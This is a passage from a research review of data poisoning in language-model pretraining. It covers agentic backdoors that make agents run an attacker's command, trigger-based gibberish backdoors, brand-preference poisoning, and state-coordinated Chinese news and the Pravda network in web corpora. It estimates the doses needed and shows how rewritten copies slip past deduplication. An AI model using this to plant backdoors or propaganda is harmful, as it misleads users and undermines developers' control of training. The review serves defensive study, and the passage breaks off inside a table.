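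A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues), tested a more harmful backdoor, which made an agent run an attacker's command. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. With poison at 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of the test prompts, compared with 52% for the middle model and 13% for the smallest.

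The largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, although the team tested the lower doses only once. The team deliberately varied the topic and style of the poisoned documents, so this experiment doesn't show what verbatim copies would do.

Poisoned text can teach a model a behaviour that the text does not contain. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to give secret responses to secret prompts by poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data. The researchers propose this method as a way for publishers to prove that a developer trained on their text. The result also means that searching the corpus for an unwanted response could miss the documents that caused it.

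### Preferences between brands

The effect of poisoning on a model's beliefs grows more gradually with the dose. Graf and colleagues trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens came from text favouring one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. For each pair, they took answers to 20 new questions and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's brand than to the same answer with the names swapped.

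Clean models preferred the attacker's brand slightly more than half the time. Poisoned models preferred it more often by this many percentage points:

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 |

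A tenfold increase in poisoned text never produced ten times the effect. Raising its share from 0.001% to 0.01% added 6 to 11 points. The next tenfold increase added 9 points for the smallest model and almost nothing for the largest, which had already reached an apparent ceiling of about 20 points.

At first sight, larger models seem more vulnerable to the same share of poison. But Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the same share meant 20 times as much poison for the largest model as for the smallest. Comparing models that saw similar amounts of poison gives a different picture:

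| Approximate poison tokens | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million parameters: 9.5 points | 709 million: 11.1 points |
| 560,000 | 150 million: 16.0 points | 1.3 billion: 11.2 points |
| 2.7 million | 65 million: 18.6 points | 709 million: 17.6 points |
| 5.6 million | 150 million: 20.1 points | 1.3 billion: 18.7 points |

In each row, the larger model trained on 9 to 11 times as much clean text as the smaller one, so poison made up about a tenth as large a share of its data. The effects on the two models differ by less than two points in three of the four rows and by about five in the other. Preference therefore follows the amount of poison much more closely than its share, at least before instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. If larger models also learn more from each exposure, that may hide some of the effect of dilution.

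These experiments also come closer to testing copies than the backdoor studies do. Each run used only 40 different texts of about 50 tokens each, or about 2,000 tokens in total. Supplying even the lowest dose for the largest model, 520,000 tokens, would have meant repeating each text about 260 times. Heavy repetition of a few texts can therefore change a model's answers to new questions on the same subject. But Graf and colleagues did not compare this with the same amount of varied text, so we can't tell from their result how much a copy adds compared with a new document.

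The lowest effective doses in these studies are similar when counted in tokens:

| Experiment | Change in the model | Poison tokens | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.00016% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion | Agent runs an attacker's command | 500,000 | 0.0005% |
| Graf and colleagues, 1.3 billion | Preference for a brand | 520,000 | 0.001% |
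| Zhang and colleagues, up to 7 billion | Gibberish after a trigger | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |

The similarity partly reflects which doses the researchers chose to test, and the effect size varies a lot between rows, but the similarity still gives a sense of scale. An article of 930 tokens, the average length in the Olmo 3 pool, would need about 540 exposures to supply half a million tokens.

### How much survives instruction tuning

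Most people use models that have gone through instruction tuning and safety training, which removed much of the effect Graf and colleagues had measured. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the preference for the attacker's brand had risen by 11 to 19 points during pretraining, but after instruction tuning on clean data the rise was only 2 to 3 points. With 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a difference that small could be due to chance.

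The larger models lost more of the effect. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, the shift disappeared when the poisoned texts had no labels marking a question and an answer. News articles also lack these labels, so this result may be the most relevant to syndicated text.

Zhang and colleagues found a more lasting effect. Their poisoned models still leaned consistently towards the attacker's choices after both instruction tuning and training on people's preferences between answers. The team used a dose of 0.1%, models of up to 7 billion parameters, and poison written as conversations in several chat formats. Any of these differences could explain why more of the effect survived.

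Backdoors gave mixed results too:

- The gibberish backdoor tested by Zhang and colleagues survived, in some models producing gibberish for every prompt with the trigger. Their attempt to make models comply with harmful requests did not clearly survive safety training.
- Souly and colleagues almost eliminated Pythia's language-switching backdoor with 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English.
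- In the agents trained by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor survived every later stage of training, and did so better in larger models.

Later training seems to remove a behaviour most reliably when it directly teaches the opposite. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and the German questions taught Pythia to stay in English. Developers are less likely to have examples that counter a backdoor they do not know about.

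This doesn't explain why brand preferences faded, since the tuning data was general chat and safety examples. One possible reason is that the models had seen the same 40 texts many times and tied the preference to the texts' wording. Hu and colleagues used far more varied documents, and their backdoor carried over into a chat format that the poison had never used. If variety explains the difference, verbatim copies would be less likely than rewritten ones to have a lasting effect. But the two studies also differ in model size, attack and method of measurement, so the comparison is only suggestive.

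### Damage to general quality

An attacker might instead try to make a model worse at everything, and here the share of poison matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and tested them on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the data. Copying a text ten times therefore multiplies the damage by 10ᵃ if the rest of the corpus stays the same, and doubling the clean text reduces it.

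A simple argument gives a = 2. A small share ε of poisoned text moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Near the parameters that best predict clean text, a small move raises the loss by roughly the square of the move's size, so the loss grows roughly as ε². The measured exponent, however, was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues show that fractional exponents can arise when rare examples contain much of what a model has to learn.

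They used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies, so the formula may not hold for very small shares, such as that of a single widely copied article.

### Claims that other text contradicts

A trigger is usually a phrase that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so no other text in the corpus trains the model to respond to it differently. But a false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with text that gives the correct answer.

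A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that a model has p exposures to text giving the false answer to a question and c exposures to text giving the correct one. If the texts are otherwise alike, the model predicts them best by giving the false answer with probability

p / (p + c)

For a trigger, the number of correct exposures, c, is zero, so the probability is 1 regardless of corpus size. The number of poisoned exposures then determines only whether the model learns the response. For a contested claim, c grows with the corpus. With 250 false exposures and 1,000 correct ones, the probability is 20%. If the corpus doubles, so that there are 2,000 correct exposures but still 250 false ones, the probability falls to 11%.

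The effect of poisoned text depends on its share of the text about the question, which can be large even when its share of the whole corpus is tiny. There may be almost no text contradicting a claim about an obscure company or a new rumour, so the claim could behave much like a backdoor. A claim about a famous event would need far more exposures.

Under this formula, the effect of copying on a contested claim depends on how much more the false text is copied than the text that contradicts it. If copying raises the 250 false exposures to 2,500, the probability rises from 20% to 71%. But sites also copy accurate articles, and if the correct answers multiply tenfold as well, the probability stays at 20%.

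The closest experimental test is in *Layer of Truth*, by Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025). They continued the pretraining of existing models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 well-established subjects, such as the capital of France. Some statements were true and others were false. The models then gave these shares of false answers:

| False statements in the training text | False answers |
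|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25–35% of answers usually matched neither version. False answers made up roughly 7–14%, 36–51% and at least 73% of the rest, which is fairly close to the simple formula.

Every run had the same amount of training, so the number of false statements rose with their share. One comparison still suggests that the true statements weakened the effect of the false ones. When all the text was false, the models' answers began to shift visibly after about 1,000 training steps. A run with 10% false text contained about 1,200 steps' worth of false statements, but few of the model's answers became false.

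Already knowing a fact did not always keep a model's answers about it from changing. Answers about concrete, common facts shifted more than answers about specialised or time-specific ones. However, text in which half the statements on a subject are false is much more heavily poisoned than a normal web corpus.

Other studies include false claims that ordinary web text contradicts, but they do not separate count from share:

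- Zhang and colleagues taught models errors such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest. Their poison covered 100 comparisons of facts or products in about 100 million tokens, or roughly a million tokens for each comparison. For many of these, the poison may well have outweighed the clean text that made the same comparison.
- Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced or added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a training dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that describes the study, harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.
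- The developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, added 50 documents for each of several false facts about Pokémon, while correct information remained elsewhere in the corpus. They also included documents about invented events, with different sets repeated 10, 100 and 1,000 times. That design could help to show how much a model learns from repetition beyond the exact wording.

The medical result suggests that poisoning a small share of the corpus can affect answers even on a subject with plenty of accurate text. But 0.001% of a corpus may be a much larger share of its text on a particular medical question.

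The brand experiments by Graf and colleagues do not settle the issue either. Their larger corpora presumably contained more clean text about Boeing and Airbus, yet the effect still depended on the amount of poison. But the clean models had almost no preference between the brands, so the web text probably did not strongly favour either. A constant amount of poison could plausibly be enough to shift a model's opinions where the corpus is neutral, but this may not hold for facts that the corpus states correctly many times.

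### Larger models and larger corpora

More clean data can weaken a model's memory of a text, even when nothing in that data contradicts it. The Hubble models recalled inserted texts less well when the corpus was five times as large. Souly and colleagues found almost no such effect for backdoors over a similar range of corpus sizes.

The two results measure different things. Hubble tests memory for many separate details, and its scores can fall gradually. The gibberish backdoor is one simple rule that every poisoned document reinforces, and the attack either clearly works or clearly fails. The test of 100, 250 and 500 documents could also miss a modest change in the number needed. If more clean text raised that number from 130 to 200, 100 would still fail and 250 would still succeed. The charts of when each backdoor appeared show that any such change was less than about a factor of two.

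Model size may also offset dilution. When Hu and colleagues kept the corpus and the dose the same, larger models learned the backdoor much better. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, larger models also had larger corpora, so their greater sensitivity to the poison could have cancelled out some of the dilution.

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of clean data in fine-tuning experiments. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, GPT-3.5 Turbo still needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages at least 80% of the time. An equation they fitted to the results implies that the hundredfold increase raised the required number by only about 17%. They warn that other equations could fit the same data, so this is weak evidence about much larger corpora.

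*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with ordinary instructions sometimes increased the share of misaligned answers. The experiments used 50 to 6,000 poisoned examples with up to 30,000 clean ones, and the effect depended on the combination. This finding may not apply to pretraining, but it is a reason not to treat dilution as a reliable defence.

The largest corpus in the 250-document experiment had 260 billion tokens. JoyAI-LLM Flash was trained on 20.7 trillion, about 80 times as many. Many developers also now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which adds clean text without the increase in model size that may offset it. The rule that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough is most likely to fail under those conditions. A few hundred exposures to varied documents is still the best starting estimate for a simple backdoor, but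 an estimate for a contested claim has to start with how much text in the corpus contradicts the claim.

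## Campaigns traced from publication to model

Researchers have traced two large bodies of copied political text part of the way from publication to a model: news articles that the Chinese government scripts for newspapers to print, and text from the pro-Russian Pravda network.

The Chinese articles are not known to be poisoned text, because they were apparently written for human readers. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the main study's researchers, reports no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past. But the case shows what can happen when a government has dozens of newspapers print the same text for years.

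### Scripted news in a Chinese training corpus

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. The first contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that an earlier study had classified as following a script from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central body. The second contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Cleaning and deduplication left 621,827 articles.

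The team compared these articles with the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the cosine similarity of their five-word sequences was at least 0.2. Two texts of equal length with no repeated sequences reach that cutoff when they share a fifth of their sequences. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among pairs just above the cutoff, one assistant judged that 85.6% had copied from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% had.

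About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents with keywords for political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Most of the matching documents came from sites that would not be listed as state media. Only 12.2% came from a known government domain or one of 3,383 mainland Chinese news sites, although the list probably misses some. The ten domains with the most matches supplied only about 21,000 in total, and they include the sites of a biotech company and a machinery manufacturer as well as those of the State Council and the Xinhua news agency. A count by outlet, like the one Li, Haider and colleagues made in FineWeb, would miss most of this text.

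### Why the matches do not give a multiplier

The 3.1 million matches average 4.2 per known article, or 5.0 not counting duplicate articles. These averages do not mean that each article reached the corpus four or five times.

Most of the matching documents share only sections of text with a known article. When the research assistants looked for the main subject of each pair, their most common answer was that there was none, usually because the web page combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet explains more of the matches than reprinting does. A page can also match a known article because both contain text copied from the same government document.

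Some of the known articles also come from the same script. One sample included 6,499 articles from scripts that at least 30 of a possible 46 newspapers had printed on a single day, and these articles fell into only 1,788 groups. Dividing by the number of scripts instead of articles would therefore give a higher ratio.

Deduplication, by contrast, lowers the count. CulturaX had already been deduplicated to remove near-identical texts, so the closest copies are the most likely to be missing. Nearly all partial copies would remain. For texts of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.2 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11, and FineWeb's MinHash settings would link only about one such pair in three million.

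Calculating a true exposure multiplier would also require the number of times the original articles alone appear in the corpus, which the study does not report.

Comparing the ratio with one for other text is more informative. The team ran the same matching procedure on 745,640 articles from Chinese Wikipedia:

| Known texts | Number | Matching documents in CulturaX | Matches per text |
|---|---|---|---|
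| State-coordinated articles | 621,827 | 3.1 million | 5.0 |
| Chinese Wikipedia articles | 745,640 | About 246,000 | 0.33 |

By this measure, text from a state-coordinated article was about 15 times as common in the corpus as text from a Wikipedia article. Part of the difference must come from formulaic official language, which makes matches more likely.

The Good Authority article gives a larger ratio, describing state-produced news as 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure counts only pages on Wikipedia's own domain and leaves out mirrors and quotations. Matching by text finds about three times as many documents with Wikipedia text, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

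### What commercial models recall

The companies behind commercial models may have filtered this text out. To find out, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 that were typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of character changes needed to turn the model's continuation into the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

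The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. About half of the completions still counted under a stricter limit of 20%.

The state-coordinated phrases were less predictable than the others, so a model would be less likely to complete them just by guessing. In a sample of 9.5 million documents, 6.5% of the state-coordinated phrases' openings had only one ending, compared with 44% for the other phrases, which included many standard disclaimers.

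This test shows that the models had probably trained on official phrases, but not that they had trained on whole articles. The team therefore took a random three-sentence passage from each of the 6,499 widely printed articles. For 37 of the passages (0.6%), at least one model's completion closely matched the original. Claude 3 Opus did this for 26 passages and Claude 3 Sonnet for one.

Some of these 37 are weak evidence. Four models completed a message that Xi sent after a passenger plane caught fire in Moscow, but condolence messages follow a fixed form, and a model could have reproduced much of this one by learning from other condolence messages. Another passage gives the exact interest rates that China's central bank set in May 2015. Those are hard to guess, but a model could have learned them from any news report of the decision.

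By the time the paper came out, the companies had retired most of the models it tested, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the newer models recalled state-coordinated phrases at much higher rates than the older ones, and again at least as often as they recalled other web text.

Changes to the test may explain part of this increase. According to the project's page *Memorization Evidence*, the scoring program now searches a model's whole reply for the real ending, not just the beginning as it originally did. The new scoring applies to old and new models alike, but the new models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64 and were told to continue the text without comment. Both differences give the new models more chances to match. They should matter less for the comparison between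 the two kinds of phrase, since each model answered both under the same conditions.

### Further training on scripted news

To test whether scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, one on unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers about similar topics, and one on general Chinese web text. After instruction tuning in English, each version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether that version's answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government.

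After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. This figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. After 64,000 examples, one answer changed from calling China an autocratic country to calling it a democratic one.

The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favourable, but less so, so some of the shift came from training on Chinese text of any kind. Instruction tuning in Chinese instead of English weakened the effect. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B led to the same conclusions.

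Each example had at most 512 tokens, so 6,400 of them contain up to 3.3 million tokens, about six times the lowest dose that shifted brand preferences in the pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues. The dose was also far more concentrated, since this last stage of training used only scripted news. Waight and colleagues warn that recent text has more influence on a model, and that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

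The experiment does not compare repeated articles with new ones. The team removed duplicates before training, but scripted articles still share many phrases, so the result may better reflect the effect of partly rewritten copies than of exact ones. Waight and colleagues suggest that consistent phrasing makes an idea easier for a model to learn. Another possible explanation is that the scripts praise the government more than other news does.

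Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this effect. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, against 52.8% for questions on other subjects. The team then examined 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models tended to answer more favourably about the government in the national language than in English. For newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries.

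These comparisons can't isolate the effect of copying because text in different languages also differs in what its writers believe and are allowed to publish. Censorship removes text that would contradict the scripts, which raises the scripts' share of the training data on a subject even if nobody makes another copy.

### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Pravda network's sites mainly collect articles from pro-Kremlin sources and translate them in bulk. One article can therefore produce semantic duplicates in several languages. Some addresses are for particular countries or subjects, such as the United States or NATO. *The Digital Poisoners* (Brandizzi) lists 306 domains associated with the network.

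*Pravda network infiltrates LLMs* (2025), a blog post about NewsGuard's research, puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 9,800 a day. The yearly total is more than the 86 French outlets studied by Cagé and colleagues published in 2013. The post adds that this material now appears in the output of Western AI systems, but publishing an article does not mean that any model has trained on it.

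Common Crawl had captured very little of the network's English site by then. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports only 37 of the site's articles in the whole archive in November 2024. DFRLab found about 40,000 a year later. The site grew much faster than the captured part, even though its robots.txt file and sitemap make its pages easy for crawlers to find.

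DFRLab suggests that Common Crawl's software began to rank the site more highly, and links from other sites may have contributed. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), a joint investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, found links to the network in Wikipedia's references and in the Community Notes that X users add to posts. Citing a Pravda article may therefore help more of the site's pages reach Common Crawl's archive, even if nobody copies the article's text.

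DFRLab expects these pages to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The 40,000 pages would be only about 0.002% of a single snapshot of 2.2 billion, but they could make up much of the text about an obscure claim that no other outlet has covered. DFRLab also cites the 250-document backdoor result, but the documents in that experiment all taught one response, while the Pravda pages cover many different stories.

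### What Llama 3.1 could complete

DFRLab then looked for propaganda that a model had memorised. It gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the original text. It used the base version, which has had no instruction tuning and simply continues whatever text it is given. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed, so DFRLab tested other campaigns instead:

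| Text | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, claiming that the US ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Completed almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | No text reproduced |
| Articles on the sites of Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without the article text | No text reproduced |
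| Press releases also carried on Glassbridge sites | Full text | One completed almost word for word; some contact details recalled |

Common Crawl captured the RT article 17 times in a year of roughly monthly snapshots, so at least one snapshot must have contained it more than once. The article may have been available at several addresses. DFRLab thinks the repeated captures explain why the model memorised it. That explanation fits other research on repetition, but this is a single example, and Meta's deduplication may have removed many of the captures. Copies from outside Common Crawl could also have contributed.

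The result for Reliable Russian News is harder to interpret. DFRLab takes it as evidence that a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily reach a model. Meta may well have filtered the pages out, but the model could also have trained on each one too few times to reproduce it. Nearly 10,000 pages captured once each would expose a model to the campaign's claims many times but to each page's wording only once. DFRLab did not test whether the site had changed the model's answers about Russia or Ukraine.

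The Glassbridge articles could not have reached a model through Common Crawl, because the sites load them with JavaScript. The crawler did capture the press releases, which are in the page's HTML. The press release that Llama completed advertised an Iraq War documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. PR Newswire had distributed it, and the model may have learned it from any of the sites that carried it. The completion is direct evidence that a model can memorise a press release, but it doesn't show how many copies that took.

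### What completion tests can show

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, it has almost certainly trained on that passage or overlapping pieces of it. Reproduction doesn't show which website supplied the text or how many copies were in the training data. It also doesn't show that the passage's claims affect the model's other answers, since a model may recite a false article and still answer questions about the subject correctly.

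A failed completion is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn from a passage it can't recite, as the Hubble models did. Outsiders could look for weaker traces of Reliable Russian News by measuring Llama 3.1's loss on the site's pages.

These tests also need a baseline for matches that occur by chance. Waight and colleagues used ordinary web phrases, but DFRLab describes no comparable control. Articles published after the model's training data ends would work well, because the model was not trained on them.

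A larger version of the RT test could directly measure how memorisation rises with the number of copies in a real training corpus. Researchers could select hundreds of articles that Common Crawl had captured between one and 50 times, count their copies on other sites, and compare how well a model completes them.

### The dispute over NewsGuard's 33%

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims and did not publish the results for each chatbot. NewsGuard saw the results as a sign of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with false claims so that chatbots will learn them in training or find them through search.

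NewsGuard cited a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda there, as evidence of intent. Dougan told Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk shows that people close to the Russian government had thought of influencing AI this way, but not that the Pravda network existed for that purpose.

Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also argued that the prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and that NewsGuard had counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they identified it as disinformation.

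An April 2025 test covered ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. It used 13 questions, five of them from NewsGuard, and each chatbot answered every question eight times, four from Britain and four from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a link to support a false claim.

The 5% figure is only a rough estimate of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda, because it comes from just 13 questions and depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. They also asked for a yes-or-no answer, an explanation and a list of sources, which may have made the chatbots more careful than in ordinary conversation. The two audits used different chatbots and scoring rules, so 33% and 5% could each be right for their own test.

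Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links came from NewsGuard's questions or from questions about details that only Pravda sites had covered, and none came from the three questions about widely reported claims. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of question.

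But a successful flooding campaign could produce the same pattern. False text has the most influence where little other text contradicts it, whether a chatbot learns it in training or finds it through search. The results therefore show where chatbots are vulnerable, but are weaker evidence of whether anyone is trying to exploit the weakness. Alyukov and colleagues have a better argument on that question. The network translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a campaign aimed at data voids would probably be more selective, though they acknowledge that they can't rule one out.

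### Text learned in training and text found by search

Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so a false answer could come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved. A link to a Pravda article is evidence that the search found the page, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

The dates also suggest that search was the more likely route. Common Crawl had only 37 articles from the English Pravda site in November 2024, four months before NewsGuard published its figure, so few of the network's English articles could have reached the tested models through Common Crawl. Developers' own crawlers may have collected more, and the network's sites in other languages may have been better represented.

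In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, and Grok-2 gave the other six. Gemini never linked to the network but gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims. Those 14 could reflect training data, other websites or invention. Asking the same questions with search turned off would help separate these explanations, but Alyukov and colleagues report no such test.

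Copies can influence a chatbot's answers through search results or training data. A new copy can affect a search-based answer as soon as a search engine lists it, and the chatbot's operator can stop that by blocking the site. A copy in the training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, and blocking the site afterwards does not remove what the model has learned.

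## A worked estimate of the total multiplier

Suppose that a 600-word English news article is on 300 web pages, counting the original. Few articles spread this far, so the example suits an unusually popular story or one that a large network of sites republishes. The estimate covers three cases:

- **(a)** All 300 pages carry the same words, and the developer deduplicates across all snapshots.
- **(b)** The pages are the same, but the developer deduplicates only within each snapshot.
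- **(c)** The pages are 100 verbatim copies, 100 machine-rewritten versions and 100 translations, and the developer deduplicates across all snapshots.

### The inputs

No study has followed the copies of one article through every step, so the inputs come from different sources. The low and high columns list the values that give the lowest and highest multipliers.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Status |
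|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that the crawler ever captures | 90% | 50% | 25% | Assumed |
| Captured pages that pass the filters | 50% | 40% | 33% | Borrowed from English web pages in general |
| Captures that survive, per page with any | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | Measured for English state media |
| Snapshots taken while the article is online | 10 | 20 | 40 | Assumed |
| Site text left around the article | None | 100 words | 150 words | Assumed |
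| Matching rule | FineWeb | FineWeb | FineWeb | Measured (published settings) |
| Showings of a translation, compared with an English page | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Borrowed from Beam's averages |
| Value of a rewritten copy | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | Partly borrowed, partly assumed |
| Value of a translation | – | 0.3 | 0.7 | Assumed |

The central value of 0.5 for a rewritten copy assumes that about 65% of rewrites keep the claim, as in the paraphrasing test by Graf and colleagues, and that each of those is worth about 0.8 of an exact copy. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) supports a value that high. The researchers resumed the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model and showed it passages about invented subjects ten times, 100 training steps apart. They repeated some passages word for word and paraphrased others each time.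 Identical passages raised the probability of the right answer more at first, but the model forgot them faster. By step 2,000, the probability was similar for both groups.

The value for translations is much less certain, because Kazdan and colleagues compared gradients and did not measure what a model learns from a translation.

### Case (a): verbatim copies, deduplicated across all snapshots

1. The crawler captures half of the 300 pages, and 40% of those pass the filters: 300 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 60 pages.
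2. With 100 words of site text on each page, FineWeb's matching rule groups nearly all the copies and keeps one. About 0.8% of copies match no other and also stay: 1 + 60 × 0.008 ≈ 1.5 documents.
3. The original alone would have had a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of reaching the corpus.
4. The exposure multiplier is 1.5 / 0.2 = 7.5.

The number of showings cancels out because the model trains on every version equally often. An exact copy has a value of 1, so the effect multiplier is also 7.5.

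Most of this increase comes from a better chance of reaching the corpus at all. The original had a one-in-five chance, while at least one of 300 pages is almost certain to be included. If the original were on a prominent site and sure to reach the corpus, the multiplier would be only 1.5.

For the same reason, the multiplier is highest when few pages reach the corpus. In the low case, 45% of pages reach it and perfect matching leaves one document, so the multiplier is 1 / 0.45 = 2.2. In the high case, only 25 pages (8.3%) reach it and about 3.2 documents remain, so the multiplier is 38.

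### Case (b): the same copies, deduplicated within each snapshot

1. The same 60 pages have 3.8 surviving captures each, or 228 in all. Spread over 20 snapshots, that is 11.4 per snapshot.
2. Deduplication leaves about 1.13 documents in each snapshot, or 22.5 in total.
3. The original alone would have had 0.2 × 3.8 = 0.76 exposures.
4. The multiplier is 22.5 / 0.76 ≈ 30.

The low and high values are 5.8 and 190. The central multiplier is four times that of case (a), but there are 15 times as many exposures because deduplicating within snapshots also keeps more captures of the original.

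### Case (c): verbatim copies, rewrites and translations

| Kind of copy | Pages that reach the corpus | Left after deduplication | Exposures | Value | Weighted exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Rewritten | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Translated | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 41.2 | 31.2 | | 14.2 |

Dividing these totals by the original's 0.2 exposures gives an exposure multiplier of 156 and an effect multiplier of 71. The effect multiplier is 22 in the low case, where an English-only filter removes the translations, and about 200 in the high case.

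The calculation assumes that matching by wording finds none of the rewrites or translations. Such matching can miss even much lighter changes. Shilov and colleagues estimated that, for 100-token passages with about 1,000 exact copies each, removing repeated 50-token sequences would still leave about 2,500 altered versions within 20 edits of the original.

### Why the number of pages misleads for verbatim copies

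Doubling the number of verbatim copies to 600 would raise the multiplier from 7.5 to 10 in case (a) and from 30 to about 32 in case (b). Once the article is in the corpus, or in nearly every snapshot, deduplication removes almost all further copies. Using the 300 pages online as the multiplier would therefore overstate the central estimate by a factor of 40 in case (a) and 10 in case (b).

Each rewritten copy has the same chance of reaching the corpus as the original, and deduplication doesn't remove it, so 100 rewrites add 100 to the exposure multiplier. If each rewrite has a value of 0.5, they add 50 to the effect multiplier. If varied wording teaches a claim better than repetition, as *Hubble* found for large models asked about a person by name alone, the value could exceed 1 and the number of pages would understate the effect. Translations can also add exposures one for one, but only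 if the corpus includes their languages and training samples them as often as English text.

### Which factor matters most

The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their central values. It gives the effect multiplier.

| Change | Case (a) | Case (b) | Case (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 30 | 71 |
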